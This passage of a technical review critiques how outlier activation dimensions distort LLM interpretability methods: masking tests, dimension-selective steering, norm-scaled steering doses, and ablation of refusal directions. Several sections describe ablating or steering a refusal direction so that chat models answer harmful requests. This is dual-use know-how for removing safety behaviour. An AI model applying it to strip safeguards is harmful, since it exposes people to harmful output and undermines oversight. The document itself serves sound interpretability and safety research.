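They then had GPT-4o-mini label the 100 tokens with the highest values for each dimension. In the biology questions, biology terms made up 84% of these tokens for dimension 334 and 73% for dimension 2106. In the maths questions, 34% of the tokens for dimension 1046 were numbers and 19% were variables. Larger models gave similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, dimension 4055 has high values on the names of subjects, much like dimension 334 in Gemma.

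The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Roh and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to prefer a subject label whenever one was relevant, and they don't report the share of biology labels among all tokens or for an ordinary dimension. Every biology question also opens with the same sentence, so the word "biology" in it has the same value each time. One repeated word can fill many of the 100 places, and in the chemistry questions "chemistry" was the most frequent top token.

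Variance is better evidence because it needs no labels. Dimension 1046 has a variance of 92 on maths questions and 60 on biology questions, while dimension 2106 has a variance of 34 on maths and 80 on biology. These dimensions respond to the subject, or at least to the kind of text found in each subject's questions.

It is less clear whether their size reflects that response. Dimension 334 has a value of 147 at "biology", but also 131 at "school", 121 at one instance of "the" and 116 at a question mark. Its score of about 115 comes mostly from a large value shared by nearly all tokens, and the topic adds a modest amount.

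Dimension 1046 fits the claim even less well. In a maths question about a triangle, its highest value is 0.4, at the digit "2", and the next nine highest are all negative. Since it still ranks eighth by size in maths, it must have large negative values at other tokens, or values that change sign between layers. The digits may still stand out as the tokens where the dimension is closest to zero, which would be useful information, but the dimension would then be large at tokens that aren't numbers.

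### The share of the score that comes from the start token

Dimension 334 reaches its highest value, 2,048, at the marker that opens every text. Owen et al. and Oh et al. found that Gemma-2-2B has massive activations only when this marker is present. Dimension 334 is thus an outlier dimension at ordinary tokens and has a massive activation at the first token. *From Attention to Activation* describes the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where some dimensions are outliers at every position but most extreme at the first.

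The score averages over tokens, so it includes the marker's value. In a 150-token question, the marker adds about 14 (2,048/150) to a score of about 115. Dimension 334 would easily rank first without the marker.

The marker matters more for dimension 535, which ranks sixth in biology. Its value is 932 at the marker and no more than about 15 at any other token in the published examples. In a question of 150 tokens, the marker adds about 6 to the dimension's score. That score lies between those of the fifth-ranked dimension (17) and the tenth (11), so the marker supplies between 37 and 57% of it. Because the marker is the same in every text, it doesn't help distinguish biology from maths. Leaving it out of the average would be an easy correction, but Roh and colleagues removed special tokens only when they labelled the top tokens.

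### What the damage from masking measures

Setting a dimension to zero changes it by its whole value, so masking a dimension with a typical value of 100 is a far bigger change than masking one with a typical value of 1, even if both carry the same amount of information. Some of the overlap between the large dimensions and those that cause damage when masked therefore comes from the test method itself.

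*Less is MoE* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. It ranks the feed-forward dimensions of a Qwen model by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. The 12 most important dimensions for maths problems also have unusually large activations. But the activation is a factor in the Fisher calculation, so the two measures are not independent.

Replacing a dimension with its average would be a fairer test, because it removes the information but keeps the size. Owen and colleagues compared the two methods on massive activations in Gemma-2-2B, and found that zeroing them badly damaged the model while setting them to their average did no harm. Masking dimension 334 also deletes its massive activation, so it should hurt performance in every subject, mainly because normalisation then enlarges the other dimensions. Roh and colleagues did not try averages.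 Doing so could still show that the smaller differences in dimension 334 between ordinary tokens matter, since Owen and colleagues replaced only the massive values.

Other research also suggests that the very largest values do not have a semantic role. An and colleagues found activation outliers mainly at start tokens and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changes to the architecture can suppress massive activations without making a model worse at predicting text. Raman and colleagues measured massive activations in two dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the dimension that resembles 334 is not one of them.

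A third possible role, besides scaling and carrying meaning, is that outlier dimensions may help a model predict frequent tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied dimensions in a model's last layer that have extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Eight models each had between 4 and 38 of these dimensions. Zeroing them cut Qwen-14B's accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in any model.

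When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, most models predicted a few very common words such as "the". The outliers push towards these words in every context, and the other dimensions have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. Roh and colleagues masked dimensions in the last layer as well as the others, so losing this push could account for some of the damage in Qwen-3-8B. It probably doesn't explain the damage in Gemma, because zeroing the last-layer outliers in Gemma-9B lowered its score by only 0.4 points.

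Roh and colleagues included one control for subject specificity, comparing the effect of masking a large dimension from the subject's own ranking with that of masking the dimension at the same rank for another subject. At the third rank, masking the subject's own dimension lowered the score by 5.23 points, and masking the other subject's lowered it by 1.86. At the tenth, the losses were 3.37 and 1.75. This is good evidence that some large dimensions matter more for some subjects. However, the comparison starts at the third rank, so it leaves out the two dimensions whose masking causes most of the loss. Dimension 334 ranks first in all four subjects for which Roh and colleagues describe the ranking, so swapping subjects at that rank would usually mask the same dimension.

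### Steering with a mask

A dimension could still be useful for steering even if the masking test exaggerates its importance. Critical Dimension Steering begins with an ordinary difference in means. For each subject, Roh and colleagues subtract the average activation for questions the model answered wrongly from the average for those it answered correctly. They then add the result in the selected dimensions only:

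h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v)

The mask m is 1 for the k dimensions with the highest scores and 0 for the rest. Suppose v is (4, 0.5, −2) and m is (1, 0, 1). With α = 0.5, the method adds (2, 0, −1), whereas ordinary steering would add (2, 0.25, −1).

In Gemma-2-2B-IT, the masked vector raised average accuracy by 3.09 points and the whole vector raised it by 1.51. The masked vector did better in 34 of the 57 subjects and worse in 5, with 18 ties. In clinical knowledge it gained 12 points against 6. In formal logic the whole vector lost 8 points, while the masked vector left accuracy unchanged. Four other models gave similar results:

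| Model | Gain from masked vector | Gain from whole vector | Lead of masked vector | Unsteered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 4.63 | 2.70 | 1.93 | 38.77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.48 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 64.60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.09 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 56.53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.40 | −0.14 | 1.54 | 70.56% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.42 | 1.47 | 0.95 | 73.30% |

These figures favour the masked vector, because Roh and colleagues tried more settings for it and report the best result for each subject on the evaluation questions themselves. They tried ten settings for the whole vector (ten values of α) and 50 for the masked vector (the same ten values with each of five values of k).

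If steering had no effect on average and only moved a subject's score at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten independent settings would show an average gain of about 1.5 points, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Similar settings produce similar answers, so picking the best setting probably inflates the gain by less than this, but the inflation could still account for much of the difference.

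Roh and colleagues also report results with k fixed for all subjects, which gives both methods the same number of settings. The gain was 1.47 points with 100 dimensions, slightly below the whole vector's 1.51. It rose to 1.61 with 200 dimensions, 1.86 with 300 or 400, and 2.07 with 500. The largest lead over the whole vector was therefore 0.56 points, or about 16 of 2,850 questions.

The improvement with larger k fits poorly with the claim that the largest dimensions matter most. The most successful fixed mask covers over a fifth of the model's dimensions, and hundreds of them are about average in size. In the biology questions, the 100th-largest dimension has a score of 1.88 and the 500th has 1.19, while the average over all dimensions is 1.17.

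Comparing the models also gives little sign that the method depends on extreme values. Removing the largest dimensions harms Qwen-3-8B the most, yet the masked vector's lead is smallest in that model, at 0.95 points, of the five tested. The lead in OLMo-2-1B is twice as large, at 1.93, although Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in the larger OLMo-2-7B. The 1B model may differ from the 7B, and it may still have milder outlier dimensions.

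### Whether any small set of dimensions would do

A mask could help by removing noise. Gemma's accuracy is about 57%, so the 50 questions used to build each of its vectors split into roughly 28 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. Even if the answers had no real effect on activations, each entry of the vector would typically be off by 0.28 standard deviations (√(1/28 + 1/22)). In subjects where Qwen-3-8B scores 94%, only about three answers would be wrong, so the noise would be greater. Leaving out 1,800 dimensions removes their noise from the edit, regardless of how large the remaining dimensions are.

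In an experiment on refusal, Roh and colleagues found that steering the selected dimensions worked better than steering random ones or the whole vector. They didn't test a random mask on MMLU or a mask of mid-sized dimensions on any task. The refusal result makes sparsity alone a less likely explanation, but the selected dimensions may share properties other than size that account for it.

AUSteer, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a closer comparison. It changes at most 100 values inside a model's attention or feed-forward layers. For each pair of a good and a bad answer, it records which answer has the higher value in each dimension, then selects the dimensions where the result is most consistent across pairs. A difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 100, so size doesn't directly affect the choice.

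In Gemma-2-9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy on five reasoning and maths tasks from 78.21% to 83.96%, while adding a whole difference-in-means vector gave 81.11%. Steering random dimensions gave only 79.08%, so steering a few dimensions is not enough by itself. Choosing dimensions by the difference in their activations between good and bad answers gave 83.12%, almost as much as AUSteer, which chooses them by consistency. Both successful methods use the contrast the researcher wants to steer. Roh and colleagues score a dimension only by how large it is on the subject's questions, without checking whether it differs between right and wrong answers.

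Other methods also select dimensions by what they distinguish or cause. *GAPS* (2026) describes two earlier ones. SADI keeps the dimensions with the strongest contrast between examples, and AurA weakens neurons according to how well they separate two classes. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that steering vectors for refusal keep most of their effect with only 4 to 15% of their dimensions.

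A direct test of the size hypothesis would compare steering four sets of 500 dimensions: the largest, the next largest, a random set, and those with the most consistent contrast. It would try the same number of settings for each set and choose the strength on questions outside the evaluation set. If the next largest 500 worked as well as the largest, size would not be the reason the method works.

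## Setting steering strength by the size of the activation

To steer a model with h′ = h + αv, a researcher has to choose the strength α at which the steering vector v is added to the activation h, and a value that suits one model may not suit another. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) built vectors for concepts such as Paris in five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The raw vectors' lengths ranged from 12 to 27% of the activation's length, ‖h‖, with no clear relation to model size. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the study used these uneven strengths, a fixed layer and a crude measure of success. The trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected any one of these three problems.

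### Two rules for the norm

Many researchers therefore scale the vector to the activation:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and c = 0.1 means a dose of 10%. Xenos and colleagues use the norm of each token's activation, while *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, uses the median norm in each layer.

A second rule puts the activation back to its original length after the addition:

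h″ = ‖h‖ · h′ / ‖h′‖

*Angular Steering* (2025) does the same by rotating the activation, which doesn't change its length. If norms are fixed, adding a vector and ablating a direction are also rotations. Keeping the length normal is meant to keep activations within the range the model can handle, so that its text stays fluent.

### A 10% dose with one large dimension

Both rules treat the norm as a measure of how much an activation contains. Take an activation with 1,000 in one dimension and 1 in each of the other 4,095. Its norm is

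√(1,000² + 4,095) ≈ 1,002

A 10% dose therefore has a length of 100, but the activation's ordinary dimensions together have a norm of only √4,095, or about 64. If the steering vector lies in those dimensions, at right angles to the activation, it is over one and a half times as long as the activation's original component there.

Restoring the norm barely changes this. The addition lengthens the activation from 1,002 to 1,007, so the second rule shrinks it by half a percent. The ordinary part, which had grown from 64 to 119, falls only to 118.

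| | No outlier | One dimension at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the activation | 64 | 1,002 |
| Length of a 10% dose | 6.4 | 100 |
| Dose relative to the ordinary dimensions | 10% | 157% |
| Shrinkage from restoring the norm | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Angle by which the whole activation turns | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| Angle by which the ordinary part turns | 5.7° | 57° |

The last two rows show why a rotation is no safer. A rotation of less than 6 degrees overall can be a rotation of 57 degrees in the dimensions that hold most of the text's content.

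The error can also go the other way. If v̂ has a component of 0.99 in the outlier dimension, a steering vector with a total norm of 100 has a norm of only 14 in the ordinary dimensions. Two vectors with the same nominal strength of 10% can therefore differ sevenfold in how much they change the ordinary dimensions.

The first rule is still defensible, because RMSNorm divides by a multiple of the norm. A 10% dose therefore enters the next layer with a length of about 6.4 in both columns of the table (before the learned weights). The ordinary content it competes with has a length of 64 in the first case and about 4 in the second. The rule is right if steering depends on the vector's absolute size at the next layer, but off by a factor of 16 if it depends on the vector's size relative to that content. This is still an open theoretical question. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026),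 for instance, leaves normalisation out of its theoretical model.

### Which tokens have the problem

A constant outlier does limited damage if the researcher tunes c. In the example, a c of 0.6% gives the steering strength that 10% was meant to give, and a search will find that value if its range goes low enough. Comparing models or layers at the same percentage is still misleading.

Tuning c can't help when only some tokens have the outlier. At LLaMA2-7B's first token, the activation's norm is about 2,970, and the ordinary dimensions account for about 13 of it. A steering vector set to 10% of that norm has length 297, about 23 times the contribution of the ordinary dimensions, while the same c may be sensible at the next word.

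Using one norm for the whole layer avoids that, but the result depends on which average is used. Suppose a text has 50 tokens, the first with a norm of 9,100 and the others with norms of 100. The mean is 280, so a steering vector set to 25% of the mean has 70% of the norm of every token but the first. The median is 100, unaffected by the first token, but a dimension that is large at most tokens would still inflate it. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports such a dimension in Qwen3-235B (dimension 1423) and another in Qwen3-Next, where the largest activation is only 38.5.

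The example is also more extreme than some real models. In Roh and colleagues' figures for Gemma-2-2B-IT, dimension 334 averages about 115 and a typical dimension averages at least 1.1. The outlier therefore increases the norm, and so the steering strength, by a factor of at most about 2.4. This estimate is rough because it combines all the layers, but an error of that size could still determine whether a model stays fluent.

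### What preserving the norm did in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether steering should preserve the activation's norm. They used four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B.

If activations lie on a sphere, their norms should all be about equal. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norms on ten collections of text, including news, stories and code. At the last prompt token, the standard deviation was typically 10 to 15% of the mean in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, and 6 to 9% three-quarters of the way through, where they steered. In Gemma it was 53% at that depth. They suspect the cause is Gemma's extra normalisation of each layer's output. The choice of tokens made an even bigger difference:

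| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

In Llama and Qwen, first tokens have very large norms, which inflate the middle column. Scaling the steering strength to each token's norm instead of a typical norm therefore makes little difference while a chat model from either family is generating text, but a large difference on the prompt, which contains the first token.

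*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured still less variation in norm at the last token of question-and-answer pairs, 2 to 8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 3% in Qwen2.5-7B beyond the first three layers. But similar norms are not evidence that outliers are absent, because one constant large dimension is enough to make activations look as if they lie on a sphere. In the worked example, the ordinary part could vary fourfold, from 32 to 128, and the total norm would change by less than 1%.

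Aparin and Gaintseva also found that linear probes detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well after every activation was scaled to length 1, and that probes given only the norm did little better than chance. They conclude that concepts lie in an activation's direction, not its length. The same caution applies here, because rescaling changes little in models whose norms hardly vary. Gemma's norms vary more, which makes it the more informative case, and its probe accuracy also stayed within a point after rescaling.

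They compared six steering rules using the same vectors. Restoring the norm after an ordinary addition barely changed the target behaviour or perplexity. One reason to expect this is the half-percent shrinkage described above. Another is that RMSNorm removes the overall length anyway, so restoring the norm can only change how large the later layers' additions are relative to what is already in the residual stream.

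A further experiment fixed the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector, and changed only the norm. The perplexity figures are multiples of the unsteered model's:

| Cosine with the steering vector | Perplexity, norm preserved | Perplexity, norm 20% larger | Gain on target tasks, norm preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points |
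| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 152 | 83.5 | 3.5 points |

Most of the benefit arrives by a cosine of 0.3, where the norm makes almost no difference. Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise the last row, where a larger norm cuts perplexity from 152 to 84 times its normal level, but the model is no more useful at 84 times than at 152.

They argue that strong steering at fixed length does damage because it leaves less room in the activation for everything else. Outliers are another possible cause. Turning an activation to a cosine of 0.7 at fixed length shrinks the rest of it to about 71%, including any massive activation, whereas addition can leave that value unchanged. Some models add values in their last layers to cancel the massive activation, and these might then no longer match it.

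Nobody has tested that idea, and Aparin and Gaintseva did not examine outlier dimensions. They noticed the unusual first tokens but measured only total norms, not how much each dimension contributed. In their most relevant experiment, they disturbed steered activations while keeping both the norm and the cosine fixed. The larger of two disturbances raised perplexity by 32 to 43% along the directions in which activations vary most, and by 15 to 21% along random ones. They tried very few directions, but the result suggests that moving an activation the same distance can have different effects depending on the direction.

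Other researchers still favour preserving the norm, and the method in *Selective Steering* (2026) is designed to do so. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a defence against harmful prompts worked better when it rotated activations than when it made a matched addition. The two edits also moved the activations in different patterns, so preserving the norm may not explain the better result.

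### Random vectors of equal size

A large enough change to a model's activations, in any direction, alters what the model does. If the nominal steering strength understates the size of the change, as in the example, a researcher can easily credit the direction with an effect that comes from size alone. Researchers can avoid this mistake by repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length.

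In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used random vectors to steer chat models that had refused all of 100 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model and the request, and averaged 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B across all the requests. Incoherent answers counted as safe, and Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on exam questions at the strength used, so the rise can't be explained just by broken models producing noise. Vectors for harmless concepts raised compliance about as much, although they were nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. So if a vector meant to weaken refusal raises compliance to 5%, that alone doesn't show that the vector has anything to do with refusal.

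Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, withdrew a steering result after adding a control with random directions. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction had appeared to flip 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. The control used 20 random directions at half and at the full norm of the activation. In this test, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while the random directions flipped as many as 61% at half the norm and 83% at the full norm (95th percentiles). The random directions did this by pushing the scores that separate the two kinds of reply towards zero. The flip count therefore measured disruption and missed the harmfulness direction's own effect, which was to move every score the same way.

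Wu and colleagues counted a concept as steerable only if its vector made the concept's words more likely relative to a rival concept's words, the rival's vector had the opposite effect, and random vectors had neither effect. They chose the layer and steering strength using a separate set of concepts. Between 71% and 100% of concepts passed this test in each of the five Qwen3 models.

Outliers, however, complicate the choice of a random control vector. A vector drawn uniformly from all directions has almost none of its length in any single dimension. Suppose a steering vector of length 1 has a component of 0.9 in the outlier dimension. When both vectors are scaled to length 100, the steering vector moves the ordinary dimensions by 44, while the random vector moves them by about 100. The control is therefore a much harsher intervention, and a real steering effect may look unremarkable in comparison.

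Drawing random vectors with the same variances and correlations as real activations has the opposite problem. Reblitz-Richardson found that one dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. The 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between pairs of these random vectors was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo, so the Qwen control was close to reusing a single vector, apart from sign. A 59% share is too small to produce a cosine of 0.995, so the variance must have been even more concentrated in the activations behind that figure. To compare directions, he proposes standardising each dimension first, leaving out the tokens with massive activations.

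A fairer control for steering would keep the steering vector's values in the outlier dimensions, then shuffle the remaining values and flip their signs at random. It would match the original vector in total length and in length over the ordinary dimensions.

### Other ways to measure size

The obvious correction is to leave the outliers out of the norm:

h′ = h + c‖h_ord‖ v̂

where h_ord contains only the ordinary dimensions. In the example, a 10% dose is then 6.4, as intended, provided v̂ is also scaled to length 1 over those dimensions. A researcher who would rather not list the outliers can multiply the median magnitude by √d, which gives 64 here. (If the values follow a bell curve, the result needs dividing by 0.67.) The arithmetic is sound, but no published experiment appears to compare either measure with the full norm. Neither makes it sensible to steer a token with a massive activation,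 and it is simpler to leave such tokens alone.

Another option is to measure the activation after RMSNorm, as the next layer receives it. This works only if the measurement includes the learned weights. Without them, every activation has a length of √d, so 10% of that is the same dose as before. Including the weights may almost remove the outlier. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports weights as low as 0.006 for outlier dimensions, against an average of about 1. In the example, normalisation reduces the outlier from 1,000 to 64, and a weight of 0.006 reduces it further to 0.4, while the ordinary dimensions keep a length of 4.1. A tenth of the total length then corresponds to a dose of 6.4 in the residual stream, the same as a tenth of the ordinary dimensions' norm. However, the small weights belong to dimensions that are large at most tokens, and dimensions with massive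 activations may not have them.

A researcher can also add the vector after normalisation. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors at most layers gave an average score of 35 to 40% on six maths benchmarks, but those at two late layers gave only about 21%. Adding the vector after the next layer's input normalisation largely restored the lost performance. This could be because normalisation had been dividing the vector by a large number, but the experiment did not test for outliers. The change also sends the vector directly into one layer's attention, without adding it to the residual stream that later layers read.

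## Removing a refusal direction: which dimensions carry it

Directional ablation, h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂, subtracts an amount that depends on the activation h, whereas a researcher who adds a steering vector chooses how far to move each activation. An outlier dimension can therefore change the size of the ablation edit. This matters most in research on refusal, where ablation is the standard test of whether a model's safety behaviour depends on a particular direction.

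### What the test is meant to establish

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and selected one direction. Ablating it throughout the model sharply reduced refusals on 100 new harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. They concluded that this direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

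They were more cautious about what the direction means, since it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is also more cautious about ablation, which it treats as evidence that a direction is relevant but not as proof that the behaviour works through it.

The claim that refusal needs the direction r̂ depends on the assumption that a dot product of zero with r̂ means there is no refusal signal. This assumption can be wrong if one dimension is very large.

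### How a constant of 50 enters the edit

Take the same activation as in the steering-strength example, with 1,000 in one dimension and a norm of 64 in the ordinary dimensions. Suppose r̂ has a component of 0.05 in the outlier dimension. Suppose also that the ordinary dimensions contribute 2 to the dot product for a harmless request and 7 for a harmful one. Then

r̂ · h = 0.05 × 1,000 + 2 = 52 (harmless)

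r̂ · h = 0.05 × 1,000 + 7 = 57 (harmful)

Ablation subtracts 52 or 57 times r̂, but the refusal signal is only the difference of 5 between them. The outlier hardly changes, falling from 1,000 to about 997. Nearly all of the subtraction affects the ordinary dimensions, which together move by more than 50, compared with a norm of 64.

After the edit, the whole vector has a dot product of zero with r̂ because the outlier's +50 cancels about −50 from the ordinary dimensions. If the next layer gives the outlier dimension a small weight, as happens in some models, that layer receives a signal of about −50, which is below the harmless average by about ten times the normal gap. The edit has then removed the difference between the two requests and also added a strong steering vector pointing away from refusal. If the model stops refusing, either change could be the reason. If r̂'s outlier component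 were −0.05, the added vector would push towards refusal, and a researcher might conclude from the same test that the direction doesn't matter.

A small difference between the outlier's averages in the two sets is enough to produce a component of 0.05. If the difference in means has a length of 5, the outlier's entry has to be just 0.25, which is one part in 4,000 of the outlier's value. With 128 requests in each set, chance alone produces an entry of that size when the outlier's standard deviation is 2 (2 × √(2/128) = 0.25). If the outlier has exactly the same average in both sets, its component is zero and the problem disappears.

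Real models are often less extreme. In Roh and colleagues' figures for Gemma-2-2B, dimension 334 averages about 115. A refusal direction with a component of 0.05 in that dimension would add a constant of about 6 to the dot product, while the norm of the ordinary dimensions is at least 50 or so. The effect is larger at first tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, even a component of 1/64 in a massive dimension, typical of a random direction, adds 40 to the first token's dot product, three times the norm of the ordinary dimensions. Removing the direction changes the massive activation itself by less than 1, so it is much milder than setting that activation to zero.

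Arditi and colleagues' results suggest that the directions they selected were not badly distorted. In the largest model of each of five families, ablation changed accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU by at most 1.4 points. Moving the ordinary dimensions by most of their norm would probably have done more damage. But their selection procedure favoured directions that changed the model's behaviour little on harmless requests, so it would tend to reject distorted ones, and methods without that check are less protected against them.

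### Measuring from a reference mean

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is the wrong starting point, because typical activations lie far from it and most behaviours are present to some degree. Their method, affine concept editing, measures from a reference activation μ₀, the average over harmless requests:

h′ = h − (r̂ · (h − μ₀)) r̂

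An "affine" function is a linear function plus a constant, and r̂ · μ₀ is the constant here. The formula sets every activation's component along r̂ to the harmless average instead of zero. Researchers can then add a multiple of the difference in means, where a multiple of 0 gives the harmless average and a multiple of 1 gives the harmful average.

In the example, r̂ · μ₀ is 52. An average harmless request is unchanged, and a harmful one moves by 5. The constant 50 appears in both h and μ₀, so it cancels regardless of its cause.

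A variable outlier doesn't cancel. The table shows what happens when its value rises or falls by 10%:

| Request | Outlier value | r̂ · h | Plain ablation removes | Affine editing removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,000 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 57 | 57 | 5 |
| Harmless | 1,100 | 57 | 57 | 5 |
| Harmful | 900 | 52 | 52 | 0 |

In the last row, affine editing leaves a harmful request unchanged because the smaller outlier exactly cancels the refusal signal. In the row above, it edits a harmless request as if it were harmful. If the outlier is 1,000 in half of texts and −1,000 in the other half, its average is zero, so the reference mean doesn't correct for it.

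Massive activations are variable outliers that are especially hard to handle. Marshall and colleagues compute the reference at the last token of the prompt but edit every token, so the reference is wrong for a first token with a value in the thousands. Armstrong's edit of Gemma-2-27B, which also used averages from ordinary tokens, did nearly all its damage through the first token.

Marshall and colleagues tested refusal in ten models. Affine editing helped most clearly in a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which produced nonsense after plain ablation but readable text after affine editing. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. A large constant along r̂ would have that effect, but they did not report whether it came from a few dimensions or many.

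Affine editing also controlled Llama 3 8B more consistently than adding a vector alone, though the best settings went beyond the two averages. In preliminary tests, LEACE, an erasure method based on whitening, did not improve control and often made it worse.

In COSMIC, Siu and colleagues found that affine editing suppressed refusal better in two Gemma models, while plain ablation worked better in Qwen2.5-72B. Gemma's large activations make the first result plausible. However, the study applied plain ablation throughout the model and affine editing at a single point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of affine editing's reference mean.

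### Keeping the largest coordinates of the direction

The arithmetic above depends on how r̂ spreads over the dimensions, which researchers have only recently begun to measure. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, did so in four chat models with roughly 2 to 24 billion parameters. They ranked the coordinates of each refusal direction by size and kept the fewest that together hold 95% of its squared length. Their edit calculates the dot product from those dimensions only:

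h′ = h − (r̂ · (m ⊙ h)) r̂

The mask m is 1 for the dimensions they kept and 0 for the rest. For comparison, they ran the edit with only the smallest coordinates. They measured success as the share of 512 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a separate classifier, and compared it with the result for the unmasked direction.

| Model | Dimensions holding 90% of squared length | Dimensions holding 95% | Effect with the largest dimensions (95%) | Effect with all the other dimensions |
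|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.1% | 50.9% | 101.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8% | 53.1% | 99.0% | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 43.4% | 54.3% | 100.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 43.4% | 54.3% | 96.8% | 12.3% |
| Random Gaussian vector | 44.5% | 55.3% | – | – |

About half of the dimensions reproduced almost all of the effect, and the other half had little effect. Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a sparse set of dimensions aligned with the model's own axes, a "privileged basis" like the one Elhage and colleagues investigated.

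The last row of the table, which comes from a standard calculation and not from their study, makes this hard to accept. A vector whose coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve is not sparse and favors no axis. Yet 55.3% of its coordinates hold 95% of its squared length, because small coordinates contribute little once squared. The refusal directions need 50.9 to 54.3%, so they are only slightly more concentrated than noise. A sparse direction might need only 1 or 2%.

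The failure of the small coordinates doesn't require sparsity either. Those sets are exactly what remains after the largest coordinates are taken out. They contain nearly as many dimensions, but only 5% of the squared length. Since r is itself the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, the share of that difference that a masked edit picks up is

(r · (m ⊙ r)) / ‖r‖² = Σ (i kept) rᵢ² / ‖r‖²

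which is the share of squared length that the mask keeps. The large coordinates pick up 95% of the difference and the small ones 5%. An edit at a twentieth of the normal strength would be expected to fail for any direction, however evenly it was spread. A random half of the coordinates, which would hold about 50% of the squared length, would make a better comparison.

### The rotation control

To try to rule out this explanation, Siu and colleagues multiplied the refusal direction by a random rotation matrix, kept the same number of largest coordinates as before, and repeated the edit on the unrotated activations. Averaged over five rotations, the effect fell to between 0.6% and 11.2% of the original. They take this as evidence that the particular axes matter.

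However, a random rotation of a fixed vector is just a random vector of the same length. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to the original, so Qr is no longer the refusal direction. Ablating it should do little even without a mask, and the appendix reports no unmasked result for the rotated directions. The control shows that random directions don't remove refusal, which nobody doubted. (Random vectors can weaken refusal slightly when researchers add them at high strength.)

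A valid control would rotate the activations along with the direction. Dot products don't change when both vectors rotate together, so the unmasked edit would work exactly as before, and only the axes along which the mask selects would differ. The rotated direction's coordinates would follow a bell curve, so about 55% of them would hold 95% of the squared length. The masked edit would capture the same 95% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It would probably work about as well as the original while using 1 to 4 percentage points more of the dimensions.

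Siu and colleagues also found that the dimensions with the largest writes differed from layer to layer and did not match the largest coordinates of the refusal direction. They suggest that the sparse direction emerges only when many separate contributions add up. A simpler explanation is that the direction isn't sparse, so there was no special set of dimensions for the writes to match.

### A few unusually large coordinates

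The refusal directions do differ from a random vector in their most extreme coordinates. Siu and colleagues describe the coordinates as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails, and count between one and eight unusually large ones per model. By their criterion, a Gaussian vector of the same size would have fewer than one on average. Gemma-2-2B has one, which is positive, Phi-4-Mini has one, which is negative, and Qwen3-4B has eight.

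These coordinates matter more here than the 50% figure because they could be the models' outlier dimensions. An outlier dimension would produce such a coordinate if its value varied a lot between texts, or differed even slightly between harmful and harmless requests. The study doesn't identify the coordinates or compare them with activation sizes.

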